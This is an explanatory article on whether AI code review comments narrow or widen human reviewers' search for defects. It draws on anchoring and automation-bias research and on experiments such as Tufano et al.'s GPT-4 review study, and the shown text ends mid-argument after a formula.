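# How AI-generated code review comments steer human reviewers

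## How AI comments enter code review and how they could bias the reader

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Reviewers look for defects, which are mistakes that make the program behave wrongly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists better code, the spread of knowledge through a team, and shared ownership of the code as goals of review.

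Language models now often review code changes too, and their comments appear in the same window where the human reviewer works. A comment that identifies a real defect is useful, but it may also change how the reviewer reads the rest of the code. The reviewer might look mainly at the lines the model flagged, accept its incorrect comments, or find more defects than they would have alone.

### One pull request, from submission to merge

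Suppose Ana works on an online shop and adds discount codes to its checkout. She submits 60 changed lines in two files as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. Her change has three defects. Line 12 reads the value of the discount code a customer typed without checking that the code exists, so a typo crashes the checkout. Further down, the program reads the customer's saved address without checking that there is one, and guests don't have one. In the second file, it subtracts the discount a second time.

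Ana names Ben as her reviewer. She also requests a review from Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub's documentation, a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds. Copilot posts two comments. The first, on line 12, describes the crash correctly and includes a suggested change, which is replacement code that Ana can apply in a few clicks. The second is on line 30, where the program accepts a code on or before its expiry date. Copilot flags this as a mistake and suggests accepting the code only before that date. But the shop promises customers that codes work through their last day, so the suggested change would add a defect.

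Both Ana and Ben can see these comments, which look and work much like a colleague's. Who sees them first depends on the settings. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025), a project can have the AI review run automatically when a pull request opens, after each new batch of changes, or on a draft, before the author asks a person to review it. With a draft review, Ana deals with the comments alone, and by the time Ben opens the pull request, line 12 may already be right and line 30 already wrong. Since September 2026, Copilot also closes its own comments once a later change addresses them, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), so the comments still open when Ben arrives may be only a small part of what it posted.

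Ben can also run an AI tool himself and post only some of its comments, in which case he has read comments that Ana never sees. Among the developers Newman and colleagues asked about their use of AI in review, 46% generated comments and posted a selection, while 23% had the tool post its comments automatically, without editing them.

When the discussion ends, someone merges the change into the shared code. Many projects require one or more approvals first. Until recently Copilot could only comment. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that an administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number, and can limit this to certain files. The option is off by default and in public preview, but every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. Although that assessment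 alone has no formal weight, Ben will probably read it before he has made up his own mind.

Most figures on use come from companies with a stake in the tools. GitHub, which sells Copilot, reported in March 2026, in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site and that more than 12,000 organizations ran it on every pull request. Copilot averaged about 5.1 comments per review and posted none in 29% of reviews. Newman and colleagues, three of the four at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in the summer of 2026 and found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found an AI review on only 8.8% of 2.83 million pull requests written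 by AI agents. That is a lower bound, since the count depends on recognising each tool's signature. It is also a share of pull requests, whereas the survey's 93% is a share of developers, who needed to have seen only one such comment to be counted.

### Anchoring, priming and automation bias

Anchoring is the influence of information seen first on a later judgement. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and what the actual percentage was. Although everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, the group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that started from 65 gave 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce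 the effect.

People can also anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. In a second demonstration, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and adjusted too little from there. Ben's own first finding could anchor him in the same way, even without an AI comment.

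The term "anchoring" applies to code review by analogy, since reviewers don't spin a wheel or estimate a percentage. Software researchers already use it loosely. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes anchoring among programmers as over-reliance on an initial approach to writing the code. For a reviewer, the anchor would be a place in the code and a verdict on it. Ben opens the pull request, sees comments on lines 12 and 30, studies the first file closely, and only glances at the second, so he misses the doubled discount. Without the comments, he might have begun with the second file, or at least read it as closely as the first.

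Priming, in which seeing one example makes similar cases easier to notice, can work in the other direction. Tversky and Kahneman's article describes a related idea, the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. After reading the comment on line 12, Ben has missing checks in mind, and when he reaches the saved address he notices that the same check is missing there. The AI comment has helped him find a defect it didn't mention. It hasn't helped him find the doubled discount, which is a different sort of mistake, and thinking about missing checks could even make him more likely to overlook it.

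Automation bias concerns the source of the information more than its order. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights and defined the bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error is missing a real problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is following the machine's advice when it is wrong. Ben makes an omission error if he passes the second file because Copilot flagged nothing in it. If Ana or Ben accepts the change to line 30 without checking what the shop promised its customers, that is a commission error. This is also called over-compliance when the advice is a suggested code change.

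The cleanest early measurement comes from Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer screen, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The students knew the aid was fallible and the gauges and map were always right.

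Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time and students without it made mistakes on many ordinary events. Any account of AI review comments has to allow for both the errors an aid causes and the overall improvement.

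A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, suggests that the two errors need separate remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor printing "Verify" beside each instruction changed how often either error occurred. Teaching people explicitly about both errors cut the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omissions, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an instruction on the screen than to notice that one is missing.

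*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* examines a task closer to checking somebody else's work for mistakes than watching gauges is. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed medicines in a simulated system that warned of possible errors. In the simpler scenarios, correct warnings reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3% compared with no warnings, and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. Participants accepted false alarms 65.8% of the time. However, a prescription has far fewer places to check than a pull request, and the participants were students, not experienced reviewers.

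### Counting what the reader finds

A small formula keeps the gains and losses apart. Let r be the AI's recall, the share of the real issues in the code that its comments report. Let k be the share of those correct comments that the reviewer keeps, and u the share of the remaining issues that the reviewer finds unaided. Then

share of issues found with AI help = r × k + (1 − r) × u

In Ana's pull request, the AI reported one of three defects, so r is 1/3. If Ben keeps that comment, k is 1. If he then spots the missing address but overlooks the doubled discount, u is 1/2, and the total is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, or two of the three defects.

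Anchoring harms detection when u, the share of the issues missed by the AI that a reviewer finds, is lower than it would be if she worked without AI comments. The comparison has to use the same issues because those the AI misses may be harder to find than those it reports. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 90% of the issues the AI would report and 40% of the others. If she still finds 40% of the others after seeing the comments, they haven't narrowed her search, even though 40% is well below her average across all issues. Comparing u with that average would wrongly suggest a bias. Priming raises u, so if u doesn't change, anchoring and priming may both be present and cancelling each other out.

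Write a for the share of the AI-reported issues that the reviewer would have found alone, and u₀ for the share of the others. AI help then raises the total whenever

r × (k − a) > (1 − r) × (u₀ − u)

The left side is what the comments add, and the right side is what the reader loses elsewhere. Skitka's experiment provides real numbers for both. Excluding the six wrong instructions, the aid announced 88 of 94 events, so r was 0.94. Students with the aid got 94% of the announced events right and noticed 59% of the unannounced ones, or 92% overall. Students without it got 82% and 97% of the same two groups, or 83% overall. The loss on unannounced events was three times the gain on announced ones, but it applied to only six events.

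If the students had relied just as heavily on an aid that announced only half the events, they would have done worse than the students who had no aid. On these figures, the two groups would have done equally well if the aid had announced about three quarters of the events. That fraction can't be used as a threshold for code review, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, which inflates both groups' scores on those events. People may also rely less on an aid they see failing. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made.

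The formula does not account for wrong comments. Accepting the change to line 30 makes the program worse but does not change the share of issues found, so commission errors need to be counted separately. The formula also gives a misspelt comment the same weight as a double discount, although the double discount matters more to a shop.

### What studies can measure

The argument is about attention, which researchers don't observe directly. Instead, they record the issues people find, the lines they comment on, where they look, how long they take, and which suggestions they accept.

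The number of issues a reviewer finds is the measure closest to what matters in a project, and experimenters can score it by putting known defects into the code. But a reviewer may miss a defect because they lack knowledge, not because they didn't look at it. For example, they can look straight at the doubled discount and not recognise it as a defect because they don't know how the shop handles payments.

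Comments are easy to collect from thousands of projects and harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human participation on 84% of the agent-written pull requests it examined in popular projects, but noted that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) similarly warns that its measures may miss the depth of a review or discussion off the site. AI comments also make the number of human comments a less reliable sign of attention. If Copilot has already described a crash, a human reviewer has no reason to describe it again, however carefully they read the code.

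Eye tracking measures reading more directly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. Developers spent more time fixating on the labelled code, including those who reported no change in how they reviewed. The labels were about who wrote the code, so the experiment does not test the effect of review comments, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports in this area. These include Newman and colleagues' survey, in which 57% of respondents said they had used AI comments to understand a pull request or guide their attention. Gaze data is also limited, because reviewers can look at a line while thinking about the comment beside it. Total review time is even less precise, because it includes time spent reading and checking the AI's comments, and a slow reviewer may be careful or confused.

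Accepting a comment often takes a single click, which doesn't show whether the reviewer spent ten minutes checking it or none. GitHub uses thumbs-up reactions and the share of flagged issues resolved before merging as signs of quality. Copilot now closes its own comments, so a resolved comment no longer shows that a person judged the matter settled. Measures of this kind also cover only the flagged lines. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 74% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said they always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Verifying flags properly would prevent the mistake at line 30, but it would not lead a reviewer to the second file.

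## The case that AI comments narrow the search

The main evidence that AI comments narrow a reviewer's search comes from one controlled experiment. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked professional developers to review small programs, sometimes with a ready-made list of comments from OpenAI's GPT-4. They concluded that people who start from an AI review mostly look at the code it comments on, and advised reviewers to inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's comments.

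The paper came out in November 2024 and was presented in 2025 at ICSE, a large software engineering conference. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figures on how much the AI found are out of date. The figures on how people treated its comments may be less outdated. They show that reviewers who had GPT-4's comments found few of the injected issues that GPT-4 had missed. They don't show that the same reviewers would have found more of those issues alone, which the claim of narrowing requires.

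### How the experiment worked

Tufano and colleagues invited 82 developers, 32 of whom finished at least one review, and analysed the work of 29. Of these, 28 were working developers and the other was a graduate student who had worked as a developer. The 29 averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and 24 had both reviewed other people's code and had their own reviewed.

The study used six programs, each written in both Java and Python. They included a maze generator, a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, and ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Participants reviewed whole programs rather than pull requests, in which a few changed lines have to fit into a much larger system that the reviewer may know well.

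The experimenters injected 48 issues into these programs, between one and seven per program. They modelled the mix on what reviewers find in practice, so most were not defects. Going by the paper's percentages, about 14 made a program behave wrongly. The others were things like duplicated code, overlong methods, and documentation that didn't match the code. The experimenters left out bugs that crash the program, because reviewers would spot them too easily. One injected defect made the number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

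Each developer was to review three different programs, one in each of three conditions:

- With no AI review, the developer started from the bare code.
- With a GPT-4 review, the developer started from the comments GPT-4 gave when asked for a detailed review of the program. The experimenters generated one such review per program. The longest raised 14 issues, and the one for the Python stopwatch raised none, although that program had four injected issues.
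- With a complete review, the developer started from comments that pointed to every injected issue and nothing else. The experimenters wrote these themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that they were AI-generated. The idea was to imitate a future tool that finds everything important.

The comments appeared in the code editor, attached to lines of the program. Developers could keep, reword or delete them and add their own, and whatever they submitted counted as their review. Tufano and colleagues selected 72 of the completed reviews, 24 per condition, so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

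### What the reviewers submitted

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the reviewer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues reported in the end (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean; differences not significant) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
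| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean; differences not significant) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's comments reported about four more issues than those who started from nothing, a statistically significant difference. Much of the increase came directly from GPT-4's list, of which they kept 89% on average. (The counts in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably the average of the percentages for each review.) By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that live projects adopted only 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. But adopting a suggestion means changing the code, whereas participants in the experiment could keep a comment without any further work.

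The longer reviews did not contain more of the injected issues. The median reviewer reported 50% of them both with and without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's own reviews already contained 42% on average, so the reviewers seem to have added very little. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 missing more than half of the injected issues and to developers barely looking for the rest, apparently because reading its comments first had biased them. Developers given the complete review kept nearly every comment, so they usually submitted all the injected issues.

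Two developers who had not taken part in the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 (need not hold up approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The injected issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed the hexadecimal bug, and one of its low-rated comments praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain it, although the code was already clear.

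The paper concludes from this that the AI review adds low-severity issues and makes no difference to serious ones. The ratings do separate the injected issues from everything else, but they are much weaker evidence that GPT-4's extra issues were more trivial than the ones people find for themselves. Those two groups differ by 0.2 points and have the same median and quartiles. The raters also agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not rate the issues that developers added to GPT-4's list, which would have been the most direct evidence of how well those developers were still searching.

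### Time and confidence

Reviews took longer on average when developers had an AI review, but the differences could be due to chance, because the experimenters had only about 20 timings per condition after discarding 13 faulty measurements. The medians are closer together than the means, at 37 minutes without an AI review, 42 with GPT-4's and 50 with the complete one. Developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments when they had the complete review, compared with 12 when they wrote everything from scratch. Tufano and colleagues suggest that even a correct comment takes time, because the reviewer has to read it, understand it and check it against the code.

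Meta found the same problem in a randomised trial of AI-written patches, which appeared next to human reviewers' comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too, and reviews took longer when more patches were shown.

Reviewers with the complete list submitted nearly all the injected issues and unaided reviewers submitted about half, yet the two groups rated their confidence similarly, at 3.8 and 3.5 respectively. A team therefore can't learn much about what a reviewer missed by asking how confident they are.

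### How many of the remaining issues did they find?

The formula from the previous section turns these results into an estimate of u, the share of the issues the AI missed that the reviewer found. The total share found is 0.50, and GPT-4's recall r is 0.42. If reviewers kept every correct comment, k is 1 and

u = (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.14

If they kept 89% of the correct comments, the same share as of all GPT-4's comments, then

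u = (0.50 − 0.89 × 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.22

Reviewers found roughly 14% to 22% of the injected issues that GPT-4 had missed. A program had four injected issues on average, and GPT-4 missed a little over two of them. At that rate, a reviewer would add one missed issue in every two or three reviews.

This estimate is rough. It subtracts a mean (42%) from the median share found (50%), which is reasonable only if the median is close to the mean share found. If that mean was 55%, u would be between 22% and 30%. The 89% also covers all of GPT-4's comments, and reviewers may have been more willing to keep those about injected issues because those issues were more serious.

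To show a bias, even an exact figure would have to be compared with u₀, the share of those same issues that unaided reviewers found. The paper doesn't report u₀.

The published totals do limit what u₀ can be. Unaided reviewers found 50% of all the injected issues. Write a, as before, for the share they found of the issues that GPT-4 also reported. Then

0.42 × a + 0.58 × u₀ = 0.50

A result of 50% with the AI and 50% without it could reflect severe narrowing or almost none. If GPT-4's issues were no easier for people than the others, then a and u₀ are both 50%, and seeing the comments cut the reviewers' success on the remaining issues from 50% to about 20%, a severe narrowing. If people working alone would have found 90% of what GPT-4 reported, then u₀ is 21%, and there was little or no narrowing because GPT-4 had simply listed the easy issues.

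Tufano and colleagues made their data public, including the GPT-4 reviews, so the comparison should be possible. It would require sorting the 48 issues into those GPT-4 reported and those it missed, and counting how often the unaided reviewers found each kind.

Some outside evidence suggests that people find many of the issues GPT-4 misses. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) took 447 improvements that human reviewers had asked for in real pull requests and had GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, review the same code. It recommended only 10% of those improvements, and the type of improvement made no difference. The model also raised about 2.4 times as many points as the people had, and about 40% of a sample of 292 points that no person had made were worthwhile.

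If people and GPT-4 find such different things, the issues GPT-4 found were probably not just the easy ones, which favours the explanation that its comments did harm. This inference is tentative, though. The 447 improvements include only what somebody noticed, so they leave out whatever people and the model both miss. GPT-4 Turbo was also given only one file at a time, without the rest of the project.

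The 447 improvements leave out whatever people and the model both missed. GPT-4 Turbo also saw only one file at a time, without the rest of the project.

The results for the complete review hint that comments don't narrow the search. Reviewers who had it submitted 9.6 issues, of which 4.0 came from the list, so they found 5.6 others themselves. Unaided reviewers submitted 7.7 issues, of which about two (half of four) were injected, leaving roughly 5.7 others. The two groups found about the same number of other issues. If comments made people stop looking elsewhere, reviewers with the list should have found fewer. This calculation again mixes a mean with a median, and the reviewers with the list may have taken longer to find the other issues.

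The same subtraction looks worse for the GPT-4 review, where people added 4.7 issues to the ones they kept, three fewer than the 7.7 that unaided reviewers reported. But they didn't need to write down issues that were already on the list. If an unaided reviewer would have found about three of GPT-4's 8.8 issues anyway, that overlap would explain the whole difference.

### Fewer lines, or the same lines?

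The line counts in Tufano and colleagues' study are more direct evidence of narrowing. Across all 24 reviews in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 distinct lines, while developers given GPT-4's review commented on 371, or 23% fewer. Of the 484 lines, 263 received no comments in either of the other two conditions.

The number of lines that a single review covered did not differ significantly between conditions. Developers given a GPT-4 review covered an estimated five or so more lines than those given no AI review, with a standard error of about 12. Individual developers commented on about as much code with an AI review as without one, but different developers commented on more of the same code.

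Reviews of the Java number converter illustrate this narrowing. Three developers who worked without AI comments raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two in their group had commented on. Three others, who started from GPT-4's comments, raised only three such issues.

Some of this convergence comes automatically from keeping the same AI comments. Suppose Ben and a colleague both review Ana's checkout change, and both keep Copilot's comment on line 12. Their reviews overlap on that line even if each read every line with full attention. With seven kept comments per review, the overlap becomes large without any change in reading habits. A better test would count only the lines that reviewers commented on without AI prompting, or record where they looked.

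Convergence can still hurt a project that relies on several reviewers. Two reviewers who each independently find half the issues will together find 75% of them, but if both find the same half, the second adds nothing, a loss that doesn't arise with a single reviewer.

Crupi and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original experiment, later described its result more strongly, calling the AI review a "counterproductive" starting point that makes reviewers look only at the places it mentions. The experiment does not support "only", since reviewers added nearly five issues each to GPT-4's list and the researchers did not measure where reviewers looked.

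### What 24 reviews per condition can detect

The finding that GPT-4's review made no difference to whether reviewers found the injected issues is also less certain than it sounds, because the estimate is imprecise. Tufano and colleagues fitted a statistical model of whether a reviewer found a given injected issue, controlling for the program, language, issue type and reviewer's experience. The coefficient for the GPT-4 review was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351.

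The 95% range runs from −0.69 to 0.68, which means GPT-4's review could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding an issue (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). If unaided reviewers find an issue half the time, reviewers given GPT-4's review could find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time, so the range includes both a serious harm and a large benefit.

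A power calculation shows how large an experiment would have to be. Suppose unaided reviewers find 50% of the issues and AI comments lower this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

independent judgements, where a judgement is one reviewer finding or missing one issue. The experiment had roughly 96 per group, from 48 issues and about two reviews of each program. With 96, the chance of detecting such a fall is about 29%. Only a fall to about 31% would have given the experiment the standard 80% chance.

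The judgements are not independent. A careful developer finds several issues in the same program and a hurried one misses several, so four judgements from one review carry less information than four from different people. The model had no term for the individual reviewer, so its range is probably too narrow.

In addition, only the issues that GPT-4 missed are relevant to narrowing, which leaves about 56 judgements per group. An experiment would need 79 judgements per group to reliably detect a drop from 40% to 20% in the share of these issues that people find. Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be underpowered and ask for replications.

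The experiment also didn't test their advice to review by hand first, since no participant reviewed the code alone and then received the AI's comments. The advice follows from their explanation of the results, and checking it would require a test that varies the order. They say reviewing by hand first could turn up additional issues, but they don't promise that it saves time.

### Replications and newer models

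No replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. In October 2026, Yang, He and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment as the controlled evidence when they cautioned against trusting AI reviews too much, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. At the University of Zurich, Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have recruited participants for a related experiment, in which people review Java code with an AI assistant they can consult when they choose. That differs from opening a file already covered in comments. An older experiment by Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli did show reviewers existing comments, which helped them catch some types of bug, but those comments were written by people.

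A repeat with current tools could come out differently, partly because reviewers are now more familiar with AI comments. Tufano and colleagues note that lack of experience with AI review tools may have affected how much their participants trusted the comments. By 2026, nearly all the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed had come across AI review comments. Experience could make reviewers more sceptical of bad comments, or more willing to leave the search to a tool that is usually right.

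The models have also improved a great deal. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 42%, which came from small programs and included documentation and style issues.

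Still, they suggest how the balance may have shifted. If recall is 0.72 and the reader's search is narrowed as much as the estimate above allows, with u between 14% and 22%, the reader ends up with 70% to 76% of the issues, well above the 50% that unaided developers found in the experiment. With a tool that good, a reviewer could stop searching almost entirely and still submit a better review than before.

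If AI comments narrow the search, human reviewers would be more likely to miss the issues that the tool misses, which tend to be of particular kinds. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that can be recognised only by looking beyond the changed lines. The AI reviewers' scores also dropped by as much as 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the project. A human reviewer who knows the project is well placed to find such bugs, but only if they keep looking after reading the comments.

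## The case that AI comments help reviewers find more

An AI comment can help a reviewer directly by reporting a defect she would have missed. It can also help through priming, as when the comment on line 12 leads Ben to the missing address check.

Two imperfect reviewers who overlook different things find more together than either finds alone, so the AI can help even if it is no better a reviewer than Ben. It can also help if Ben searches less hard than before. The students in Skitka's experiment relied heavily on their aid and still did better overall.

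### Comments as reminders

The most direct evidence for reminders comes from before AI review was common. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two small Java changes in an online tool that imitated an ordinary review page. Each change had three injected defects, two of one type and one of another. Half the developers saw a comment, supposedly from a previous reviewer, that described one of the two defects of the same type, and the others saw no comment.

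In the first change, the matching defects were missing checks on values passed into a method, so the program crashes if a value is absent. Reviewers seldom look for these because they assume the calling code has checked the values. In the second change, the matching defects made the program return a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for. The table shows how many developers found each of the two defects that the comment didn't mention.

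| Remaining defect | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1, same type as the comment (missing check) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1, other type (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2, same type as the comment (wrong result) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2, other type (missing check) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. A comment about a neglected type of defect multiplied the odds of finding another of the same type by about 12, although with so few people the true figure could be from 2 to 68. A comment about a familiar type made no reliable difference. Spadini and colleagues had expected the comment to distract people from the other type of defect, but found no significant sign of that. They concluded that projects have no reason to hide existing comments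 from later reviewers.

Both groups faced the same two remaining defects, so these results let us compare u (the share of unmentioned issues that people find after reading comments) with u₀ (the share they find without comments). Tufano and colleagues' paper lacks this comparison. In the first change, u was 64% and u₀ was 47%, so priming outweighed any narrowing. In the second, u was 52% and u₀ was 48%, so the two groups did about equally well.

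The evidence that comments don't distract reviewers from other defects is weaker than the evidence that they work as reminders. Across both code changes, 63% of reviewers who saw a comment found the defect of the other type, compared with 71% of those who didn't. The 95% range for that difference runs from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample with the same proportions would show only a negligible effect. That is reasonable for the second change, but in the first the share fell from 82% to 67%, and a fall that large would matter to most teams.

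They also checked whether developers might be immune to priming. After the review, participants watched words containing the letter T flash on the screen, then judged whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% leaned towards T, which the experimenters took as a sign of availability bias. But everyone saw the T words, so the test can't separate their effect from what participants already believed about T, which is a common letter.

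The experimenters presented the comments in this experiment as a human reviewer's rather than an AI's. Each developer saw at most one comment, which was correct and described a problem that also occurred elsewhere in the code. Copilot, by contrast, posts about five comments per review, and some are wrong. A full AI review might also give the impression that the whole change has been searched, which a single comment from a colleague doesn't. A reviewer with that impression has less reason to keep looking.

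A tool can also prompt reviewers to look for defects without naming any. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues built Gherald, which uses a project's history to score how risky a change is, such as how often the changed files have had bugs and how much the change's author has worked on them. They asked 48 people to each review three small changes to a Java library, 26 with Gherald's scores and 22 without.

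Participants found an average of 30% of the known defects with the scores and 12% without them. Half of those with Gherald found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. The difference in the share of defects found was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that the tool does harm. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Participants also found defects faster with Gherald, but that difference was not significant.

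Yu and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 participants. Ninety finished, and the researchers excluded 42 of them, including people who said they hadn't fully understood the tasks or the code, leaving 48. The result is encouraging for the idea that information from a tool can improve a reviewer's search. But a reviewer using Gherald's scores learns where to be careful and still has to find the defect herself, whereas an AI comment gives her a finding she can simply accept.

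### Different blind spots

Crupi and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 Turbo with human reviewers includes examples of what each missed. In one pull request, a program shortened two lists of website domains, one for successful renewals and one for failures, but stored the shortened list of failures under the other list's name. The model caught this mistake, which the human reviewers missed. In another, a developer changed a constant from a "time" to a "duration" but left "TIME" in its name. A human reviewer asked for a new name, but the model suggested nothing.

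Even counting related but vaguer remarks, the model matched only 23% of what people had asked for. Crupi and colleagues concluded that AI review is useful as an extra check after manual review. They didn't expect it to save time, since people would still have to read the code and also check the model's comments. Of the sampled comments they could judge, 25% were not meaningful.

Human reviewers and AI agents differ partly in what they comment on. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that people also give feedback on understanding, testing and knowledge transfer, which AI agents rarely do.

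Yang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 past bugs provides more current evidence, though only on defects. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other 500, which surfaced later. The best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified 398 of the caught bugs and 321 of the missed ones, counting only its top five comments. Adding those 321 to the 500 that people had caught gives 821 bugs, or 82.1%, compared with 50% for people alone and 71.9% for the AI alone.

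Yang and colleagues got the 82.1% by adding figures, without having reviewers read the AI's comments. It depends on reviewers keeping every correct comment and searching exactly as well as before. The 50% comes from how they built the benchmark, which has equal numbers of bugs caught before and after merging and leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

People and the AI were also good at catching different kinds of problems. People had 2.7 times the AI's odds of catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but less than half its odds of catching the more severe bugs and about 0.6 times its odds of catching reliability problems.

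A second AI review adds less than a human one. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that found about 57% of the bugs on its own. Merging the reviews raised that share by less than five percentage points, at more than five times the cost. If the five reviews had missed bugs independently, they would have found nearly 99%. The merging agent may have dropped some correct findings, but much of the shortfall probably comes from the same model missing the same bugs each time. Adding the human reviewers' findings to those of the best AI reviewer raised the share of bugs found by ten percentage points.

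### People working with a model's critiques

In 2024, OpenAI tested human reviewers working with AI comments. ChatGPT's training relies partly on human contractors who judge its answers, and they miss errors. OpenAI therefore trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes comments on problems in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The contractors mostly reviewed short Python written by ChatGPT, which is very different from reviewing a pull request in a large project.

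Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques of this code, taking about 50 minutes each. Some started with a blank form, and others with one containing CriticGPT's comments. The second group often kept the comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

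On code in which an earlier contractor had already found a clear problem, the results were as follows:

- **Comprehensiveness:** Contractors with CriticGPT's help left out serious problems less often than contractors alone. They did not do better on this than CriticGPT alone.
- **Invented defects and nitpicks:** Contractors alone produced the fewest, CriticGPT alone produced more, and contractors working with CriticGPT fell in between.
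- **Overall preference:** Raters preferred the joint critiques to the human ones 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the human ones 62.8% of the time.

The contractors therefore made CriticGPT's critiques more accurate but not more complete. When the researchers had CriticGPT write longer critiques, it caught more real problems but also reported more that didn't exist. The joint critiques balanced the two better than CriticGPT alone did at any length the researchers tried.

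Beating the human alone shows that the comments help the person. Beating the model alone would show that the person adds something to the model, which is the reason for keeping her in the process. In the notation used earlier, where r is the AI's recall and k is the share of its correct comments that the reviewer keeps, she finds more than the AI alone only if

(1 − r) × u > r × (1 − k)

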